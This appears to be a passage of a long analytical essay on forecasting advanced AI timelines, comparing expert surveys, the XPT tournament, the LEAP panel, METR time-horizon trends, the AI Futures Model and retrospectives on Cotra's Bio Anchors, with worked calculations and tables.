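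Until someone does this, the evidence is indirect. The brain's capacity did not change between 2022 and 2023, and hardware had been improving for decades, so neither is an obvious reason for the date to jump by 13 years. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys is a more likely reason, because it showed researchers what AI could do. Respondents who did their first degree in Asia also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Computers are no faster in Asia, so something other than the capacity of brains and computers probably explains this difference.

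The researchers' opinions still have some value. A builder can judge how long a house will take without working out the weight of the bricks, and AI researchers see every day how much more a program achieves with more computing. But the builder has learned from the delays on many finished houses, while AI researchers have no earlier arrival of human-level AI to learn from.

If expertise helps in forecasting advanced AI, experts should do better than laypeople. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared the two groups' dated predictions in 2012. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, apparently referring to their work, reports that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. But human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so only predictions whose dates had passed could count as wrong. For the rest, a comparison could show at most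 that experts and laypeople gave similar dates. That would still be a bad sign, because relevant knowledge of brains or computers should have led experts to different conclusions.

### A tournament that collected inputs as well as dates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a more direct test, because participants forecast some of the physical quantities as well as the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from fields including AI, nuclear risk and biological risk. Over four months, participants made forecasts about catastrophic risks alone and then discussed them in teams, with prizes for persuasive explanations. The outcomes of distant events won't be known for decades, so for these the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

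Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares several answers to roughly the same question. One set of answers gave dates for "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those set in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060. The experts' median was 2046, as was the median of the nine AI specialists who answered.

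For the comparison with Bio Anchors, the analysts put the superforecasters' median forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model, without changing its distribution for the training requirement. This produced a median date of about 2080 for transformative AI, some 20 years later than the superforecasters' direct forecast for advanced AI.

The two dates are compatible, because a system could meet all four criteria for advanced AI without transforming the economy. Other questions used stricter criteria. For one, forecasters predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. After the tournament, the organisers also asked directly for the probability of AGI and of transformative AI by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that either can fully replace human labour or transforms the economy just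 as profoundly. Their threshold for transformative AI was a year in which the world economy was over 15% larger than in any earlier year. The table shows the superforecasters' median answers beside the model's results.

| Source of the probability | 2030 | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors with Cotra's inputs | 8% | 46% | – | 78% |
| Bio Anchors with the superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 35% | 61% |
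| Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% | 21% | – | 75% |
| AGI, asked directly | – | – | 13% | – |
| Transformative AI, asked directly | – | – | 3.8% | – |

The first two rows show how much hardware assumptions can change a forecast. Both use the same assumptions about the brain and about how much computing training requires, but the median moves from about 2052 to about 2080. Raising the brain's capacity from 10¹³ to 10²¹ FLOP/s would cause about half of that 28-year delay if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and training compute rises in proportion to brain capacity.

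The superforecasters' predictions of Bostrom's opinion agree well with Cotra's model. A straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2077. The superforecasters may have reasoned in much the same way as Cotra, but the agreement could also be a coincidence, because Bostrom's opinion and the affordability of a training run are very different things to forecast.

The last two rows are much harder to reconcile with the model. The superforecasters' inputs imply a 35% chance that developers will be able to afford the necessary computing by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI only a 3.8% chance of arriving by then. These figures are consistent if they thought affordable computing had only about a one-in-nine chance of leading to such rapid growth. They might also have rejected Cotra's estimate of the computing required, which nobody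 had asked them to endorse. Hadshar therefore warns against treating the model's output as the forecasters' view.

Some of the answers conflict with each other, even without comparing them to a model. In the follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.8%, but their median for growth above 15% by 2100 was 3%, although that is the same event with 30 more years to happen. About 26% of them thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by 2072. The experts were no more consistent, at 36% and 61%. The organisers paid for careful answers in the tournament but not in the follow-up, which may explain some of the inconsistency. The release of ChatGPT doesn't explain why the direct answers put AI so late, because most of the follow-up period came after it, and it gave people a reason to expect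 AI sooner.

Discussion brought the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI closer together, reducing their standard deviation by 38% over the tournament. The standard deviation of the AI specialists' dates grew by 35%, but with nine people this could easily be chance. The superforecasters' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because a scoring rule that rewards people for predicting one another's answers also gives them a reason to agree.

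In their written explanations, some participants pointed to recent progress in AI and to the possibility that larger models would keep improving. Some looked at how fast data processing had improved over the previous 78 years, and some cited Cotra's Bio Anchors report and Karnofsky's forecasts. An expert's date may therefore depend on an estimate of the brain's computing capacity, even if the expert has never considered the brain. A forecaster who averages the tournament's dates with the Bio Anchors forecast may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

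### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the AGI forecast described at the start. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the panel's experts, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can measure how individuals change their minds, whereas a survey that recruits new respondents for each round can only compare groups.

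For example, the panel has twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about three quarters of participants had moved by no more than one level, so the change was gradual.

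In the AGI forecast of April and May 2026, the median date was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which each group gave an 80% chance, so they are later without that assumption. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points puts their median date without the assumption at about 2057.

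A second condition is that more than half of the panel must agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a clear answer even though nobody is likely to test a system in every non-physical occupation. But people may be slow to recognise AGI or reluctant to say it has arrived, and a panellist who expects such a delay should give a later date than the date they expect the technology to meet the definition.

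Questions about what a panel will think are also easy to misread. The institute had earlier asked what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario would answer 23% while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. Someone who saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it, and otherwise expected nobody to, would give the same answer but put the chance of a majority at 23%. The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability of a majority.

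Comparing the experts' 2050 with the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023 can't show whether experts as a whole have become more or less optimistic, because the milestones, the groups and the methods of combining answers all differ. In most respects AGI, as the institute defines it, is the easier milestone. It excludes physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and lets it cost up to five times as much as a person. Yet its date is later, even though the panel answered after more than two further years of rapid progress. Part of the reason may be that AGI has to be commercially available and recognised by the panel, while HLMI only has to be feasible.

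The same round of the panel also offers some evidence that knowledge affects forecasts of nearer events. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Unlike AGI, this milestone lies on a scale that METR had already used to measure many AI systems, so an informed panellist could start from the current value and its recent growth, without estimating the brain's capacity or forecasting chip speeds.

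## Forecasts from the measured progress of AI systems

Panellists who forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks could start from a measured value and its recent growth. Some forecasters also extend measured trends in AI progress to predict much larger milestones. They don't need to know the brain's capacity, but they have to decide for themselves what level of performance would count as reaching the milestone, and many still need figures for hardware.

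### A compute requirement from language models

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates the compute requirement from experiments on language models. These models read text in fragments called tokens and give each possible next token a probability. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained over 400 language models and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law:

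loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N⁰·³⁴ + 411 ÷ D⁰·²⁸

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 1.69 reflects the unpredictability of human writing, which no model could remove. The rest is excess loss, which shrinks as developers use more compute to train larger models on more text.

The Direct Approach converts the excess loss into a test of imitation, in which an ideal judge knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given passage. As the judge reads human writing, the evidence that a person wrote it grows with each token, on average by the excess loss. The judge needs evidence of ln 9, or about 2.2, to go from even odds to nine to one. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, divided optimally between model size and data, the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.11, so the judge needs about 20 tokens.

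People are much worse judges than this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person needs 50 times as much text, or 1,000 tokens, to tell the model's writing from a human's. For the model to pass as human over a whole scientific paper, which might have 10,000 tokens, its excess loss would have to fall tenfold. That takes about three million times as much compute by the 2022 formula. The total is then about 3 × 10³² FLOP, which is between Cotra's medians for the short-horizon network and the genome anchor, although the calculation uses no biology.

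Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound. If an expert can't tell a model's research papers from those of good scientists, the model should be able to write papers as useful as theirs. But a model could do useful research even if its papers were easy to tell from a scientist's, and developers may find more efficient ways to train it than imitating text. The bound holds only if the scaling law continues far beyond the tested range and there is enough data. It also assumes that finished papers contain enough information about how to do research, which is doubtful because scientists rarely write up their failed attempts.

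This approach requires judgements about how long the imitation must last and how perceptive the reader is, instead of an estimate of the brain's capacity. If people needed only five times as much text as the ideal judge to detect the imitation, instead of 50, the requirement would rise by 6.5 orders of magnitude, to about 10³⁹ FLOP. That increase is larger than the four orders of magnitude between Carlsmith's low and high estimates for neuron signalling.

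### How METR times a task

More recent forecasts mostly rely on tests of what AI systems can do. The best known of these tests measures the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent, which is a model with tools that let it act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has this form if task length is on a logarithmic scale:

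chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks.

Success rates vary a lot between tasks of the same length, which the curve does not show. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

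A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. The tasks also differ from most jobs in having clear instructions and results that a computer can score.

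*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had needed new tasks because its previous set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Long tasks are hard to calibrate because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each one. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times (METR, 2026).

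An independent analysis suggests that the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR's method treats the human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in them and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error as large as the typical difference between individual people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, a pattern that could change the doubling time.

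Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent an equal amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This could distort the older part of the trend. It matters less for progress since March 2025, when the leading horizon was already about an hour, because difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes.

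### From a horizon to a date

To forecast a date, a forecaster must also decide how long a time horizon would count as advanced AI. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, assumes a working year of 2,000 hours, and compares the recent doubling time with the seven months METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

| 50% horizon required | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
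|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| One working year | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Three working years | 7.8 | March 2029 | mid-2031 |
| A 40-year career | 11.5 | May 2030 | August 2033 |

If the fast trend continues, raising the required task length from a month to a whole career delays the forecast date by less than three years, because the doubling time is short. The choice of threshold therefore seems to matter fairly little, but no threshold is adequate if the tasks leave out an ability that the event requires.

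METR has tested for this with tasks that demand more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can easily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Training it to choose a research direction is harder, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

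Results from actual workplaces are also weaker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates were based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

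An early date is still possible despite a gap of that size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen, and the table's dates will be more than 18 months too early for real work. Five months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but the internal horizon is the right quantity to watch.

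### The parts of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

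The model measures progress in effective compute, which grows faster once AI helps researchers improve the software. To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it requires. Cotra had used biological anchors for this step. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizon. It chose a horizon that seemed long enough and estimated how much effective compute AI would need to reach it.

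Nobody knows which horizon is long enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. These and other changes moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and similar changes moved Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

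A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much each revision contributed. Dividing the required horizon by three removes 1.6 doublings, which would save six to nine months. If ten doublings remained after that, a doubling time of four months instead of 5.5 would save another 15 months. So the change in the measured growth rate probably mattered more than the change of mind about the threshold.

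*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two alternatives that the group had by August. One relies on revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so a forecaster can guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and calculate the corresponding ECI score. This ties the forecast to something that companies measure carefully. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company sets aside for customers, and no company has yet had an Automated Coder, so there is no actual revenue figure on which to base the guess.

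The group gives most weight to the other alternative, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The threshold is easier to think about for this measure, because an AI that can do all the coding should make coding many times faster. However, the current speed-up is harder to measure than a time horizon.

### Working out the August 2026 forecast

A simplified version of the speed-up method needs only three inputs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates of these were that AI doubled the speed of coding, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The calculation subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means that AI provides no help.

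The excess was then 2 − 1 = 1, and it has to reach 20 − 1 = 19. This takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or

4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The same formula shows how the date depends on each input:

| Inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Current speed-up of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
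| Current speed-up of 1.04 | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder at a speed-up of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

These alternatives come from the evidence that Lifland and colleagues considered. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of 4. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The threshold of 32 is the full model's median, which Kokotajlo lowered because AI can do some coding tasks by less efficient methods than people use.

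The growth rate rests on weaker evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up that employees reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew 12-fold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its release date. If employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, the growth rate could still be roughly right. But people who have just started to use an exciting new tool may exaggerate more, which would make the excess appear to grow faster than it did.

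Kokotajlo estimated his inputs without calculating what dates they would produce. With those inputs, the three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is still weak evidence, because one person with a settled view of AI progress chose all the inputs, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously confirmed what they already believed.

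Their own final forecasts for the Automated Coder show how much the model leaves to judgement. All three assume that development goes as fast as technically possible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

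The early dates nearly agree, but the late ones are 40 years apart. Lifland made his forecast later than the model's because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a lack of data might slow progress. Sarma and colleagues observed the same pattern across the field, where people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### The surprise of November 2026

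Three months later, a single report from METR sharply changed these forecasts. METR had examined confidential evidence at Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up AI research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

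Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.7). In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November.

Everyone in the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

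They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the existing model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

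Research taste is the ability to choose experiments worth doing. To use this method, someone must decide how good an AI's taste has to be before a company can do without people, which is as much a judgement as Kokotajlo's threshold for time horizons. The last method is the least convincing because it relies on the small fraction of simulations that predicted such rapid acceleration. If the rest missed it because the model's structure is wrong, those few may also be wrong about 2027. The group looked for the source of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

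The methods also share much of their evidence, since most of it comes from one company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. If the acceleration were only 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold on the same assumptions, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

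Cotra, who now works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, explained why a twofold acceleration would imply a much larger change in researchers' work. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra growth in effective compute has to come from software. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she estimated that software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

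Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guessed that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the 12-fold speed-up that staff informally reported. Self-reports are unreliable, but these agree with an estimate based on the models' overall progress. Neither figure requires an estimate of the brain's capacity, on which Cotra had based her 2020 forecast.

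### The case for 2040

The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster pace, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

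Erdil set out the main reasons for expecting advanced AI to arrive late in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He argued that research depends on experiments as well as labour, so a company with millions of AI researchers would soon run short of computing power to test their ideas. He also thought AI still lacked abilities that people take for granted, such as keeping a long project on course, and that acquiring them could require much more computing power. But companies can't keep enlarging their training runs at the recent rate for long, because chips, electricity and money are limited.

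METR's report tests part of this argument. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who had earlier modelled how AI might accelerate its own development, pointed out that labour had increased at Anthropic while the growth of compute had not accelerated. He reasoned that progress could not have become twice as fast if compute were already a severe bottleneck. He therefore rejected the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but thought that a shortage of compute could still limit progress later. He shifted strongly towards expecting AI research to be automated sooner, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion to follow.

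That division is sensible, and it makes Erdil's forecast weaker but still plausible. Full automation is also harder to achieve than a Superhuman AI Researcher, because AI that can do AI research may still be poor at many other jobs. But the two forecasts still conflict over the next two years. The AI Futures Project thinks superhuman researchers will probably exist by the end of 2027 and expects them to surpass other experts soon afterwards, while Erdil gives only a 20% chance that AI will be better than any expert before 2029. His judgement about the abilities AI still lacks determines how much more computing he thinks it needs, as the estimate of the brain's capacity did for Cotra. Nobody can reliably count those missing abilities in advance.

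### What outsiders know about compute

Neither the three-input calculation for the Automated Coder nor a line drawn through METR's horizons uses a hardware figure, but both assume that whatever drove past progress will continue. *METR Time Horizons* suggested early in 2026 that part of the recent speed came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies had used little compute for it at first, so they could increase the amount quickly. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share of total compute, its share could no longer rise much and it could grow only as fast as the total, so the horizon's growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth was still about tenfold a year in November 2026, but the argument remains a good reason not to extend the line indefinitely.

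The full AI Futures Model needs explicit forecasts of compute and labour. Halstead noted in August that the group had not updated these since the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more investment. The Direct Approach also needs a hardware forecast, because it estimates only how much compute is required.

Outsiders know much less about these inputs than about the speed of a chip. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI. Ten thousand Rubin GPUs running at their peak 16-bit speed could perform that many operations in 29 days. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

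An error like this need not change the forecast date. If outsiders overestimated every model's training compute threefold, they would still get the growth rate right. But if the error grew over time, they would get the growth rate wrong. Suppose that effective compute rose a hundredfold over some period, and outsiders thought that training compute had risen tenfold when it had risen threefold. They would attribute a tenfold gain to better algorithms, when the true gain was 33-fold. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, they would expect effective compute to rise tenfold over the next such period, when the true trend in algorithms would raise it 33-fold.

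Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. This makes a forecast based only on chips look worse, but chips still matter because researchers use compute for the experiments through which they discover better algorithms. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The compute used in a final training run excludes those experiments, so a forecaster needs to know how much compute companies use for each, and companies rarely publish either figure.

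Even with exact figures, a model's compute is getting harder to summarise in one number. Lifland and colleagues admit that the idea of a single amount of training compute determining capability "seems increasingly fraught". Their website now shows progress in ECI points by default instead of effective compute. In the forecasting model behind the site, each tenfold increase in training compute still adds a fixed number of points, so the predicted date depends on the hardware forecast.

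## How the forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive name years that are still to come, so nobody can test them as of December 2026. These include Grace and colleagues' date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and Cotra's median of about 2052. But people can already check the growth rates used in the calculations and the nearer milestones that experts and superforecasters predicted.

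### The growth rates in Bio Anchors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander judged that most of Cotra's premises had held up. AI improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, as she had expected, and effective compute worked as a measure of progress. But he thought her headline date was about 20 years too late.

To find the mistake, he used John Crox's 2025 comparison of the inputs to Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold in the models. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computing, though they ignored changes in the length of training runs. Their large error was about algorithms, which they expected to make compute about 1.3 times as effective each year, whereas Epoch AI's figure was 3.0.

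Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 shows that they expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year, against 3.6-fold in Epoch AI's data. Over six years, that error compounds to a factor of about five, while the error about algorithms compounds to a factor of about 150. The waiting-time formula shows what each correction does to the twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander puts between GPT-3 and AGI:

| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait from 2020 | Date |
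|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 22 years | 2042 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7-fold | 18 years | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 years | 2033 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 |

So Alexander is right that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have removed most of the error. Kaplan reported that outsiders overestimated the training compute of Anthropic's models. If such overestimates have grown over time, algorithms could account for an even larger share of the error.

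Cotra's main source for the rate of algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's study of networks that matched AlexNet. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found the simple improvements. Cotra then lowered the rate further, but that adjustment accounts for only part of the error. At the unadjusted rate, the compute needed halves every 16 months (about 1.7-fold progress a year), which would have shortened the 22-year wait only to 18 years.

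### The requirement and the brain

Crox updated both the growth rates and the compute requirement in Davidson's model, which then gave AGI in 2030. Alexander presents this date as the effect of correcting the growth rates, but updating growth alone moved the full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

The rest of the shift came from looking at what AI could already do. Crox estimated that late-2024 systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model assumed that going from 1% to 100% would take a millionfold increase in effective compute, so Crox could estimate how much more was needed. The compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, assuming 2022 algorithms. The 2030 date is an average over scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035.

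Alexander did not blame Cotra's estimate of the brain's capacity. He thought the anchors fitted well with AI's progress since 2020 and with how far it still seemed to have to go. This is weak support, because the remaining distance is a matter of impression. About half of Crox's improvement also came from replacing the model's requirement with one based on the performance of AI systems, so the corrected model's success can't be credited to the brain estimate.

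An anchor becomes less credible each time developers train a system with as much effective compute as it implies and the system doesn't transform the economy. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year for six years, the largest runs of 2026 would use the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This exceeds the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, but Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5%, so its failure would be only weak evidence against the whole mixture. At the same rate, training runs would reach the short-horizon median in about 2028 and the medium-horizon median in about 2032. The absence of transformative AI after that would be much stronger evidence that the estimated requirement was too low.

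### Whether informal judgement did better

One critic replied to Alexander that forecasts should be judged by whether they were correct, and that by this standard Cotra's was bad and Yudkowsky's much better. Another participant argued that Cotra's report deserved no credit for its length or equations, citing the story of an engineer who repairs a machine by marking the faulty part with chalk, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. In this participant's view, anyone can commission a 169-page report, and the valuable part is the judgement that makes its conclusion right.

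Alexander also gives Yudkowsky some credit. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because, if it did not, researchers would find a better method before then. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly. Yudkowsky's argument needed no estimate of the brain's capacity, and it was a good reason to distrust a forecast with a late median arrival date.

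Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to score because he declined to name a median year, and a scoring rule can't be used to compare "well before 2050" with a full distribution. His suspicion that larger versions of GPT-3 would soon stop improving was wrong.

The critics and Alexander were also comparing Cotra's date with other people's current opinions, since AGI has not arrived. Alexander says those opinions range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But in the spring of 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still said 2050, assuming AGI comes this century. If that forecast is right, Cotra's original date was very accurate.

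A reader of Alexander's review suggested a less flattering explanation for the late date, that social pressure might have largely settled it in advance. If so, Cotra would have offset a better figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose that figure because there was hardly any research on it. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update made about five changes that shortened the forecast, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. These changes show that the model could have produced an earlier date in 2020, but they don't explain why it didn't, and the suspicion about social pressure is almost impossible to test.

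### Whether the model missed a shift

Yudkowsky had also expected changes in method that a smooth curve could not capture, and reasoning models are the obvious candidate. Alexander accepts that they bent the trend in time horizons around 2024, but thinks the bend is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The bend was also in a quantity that Cotra wasn't modelling.

The critic thinks this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4, and one estimate quoted in the discussion is only 2.5 times. Progress still sped up, so a forecaster who watched only training compute would have missed the reason.

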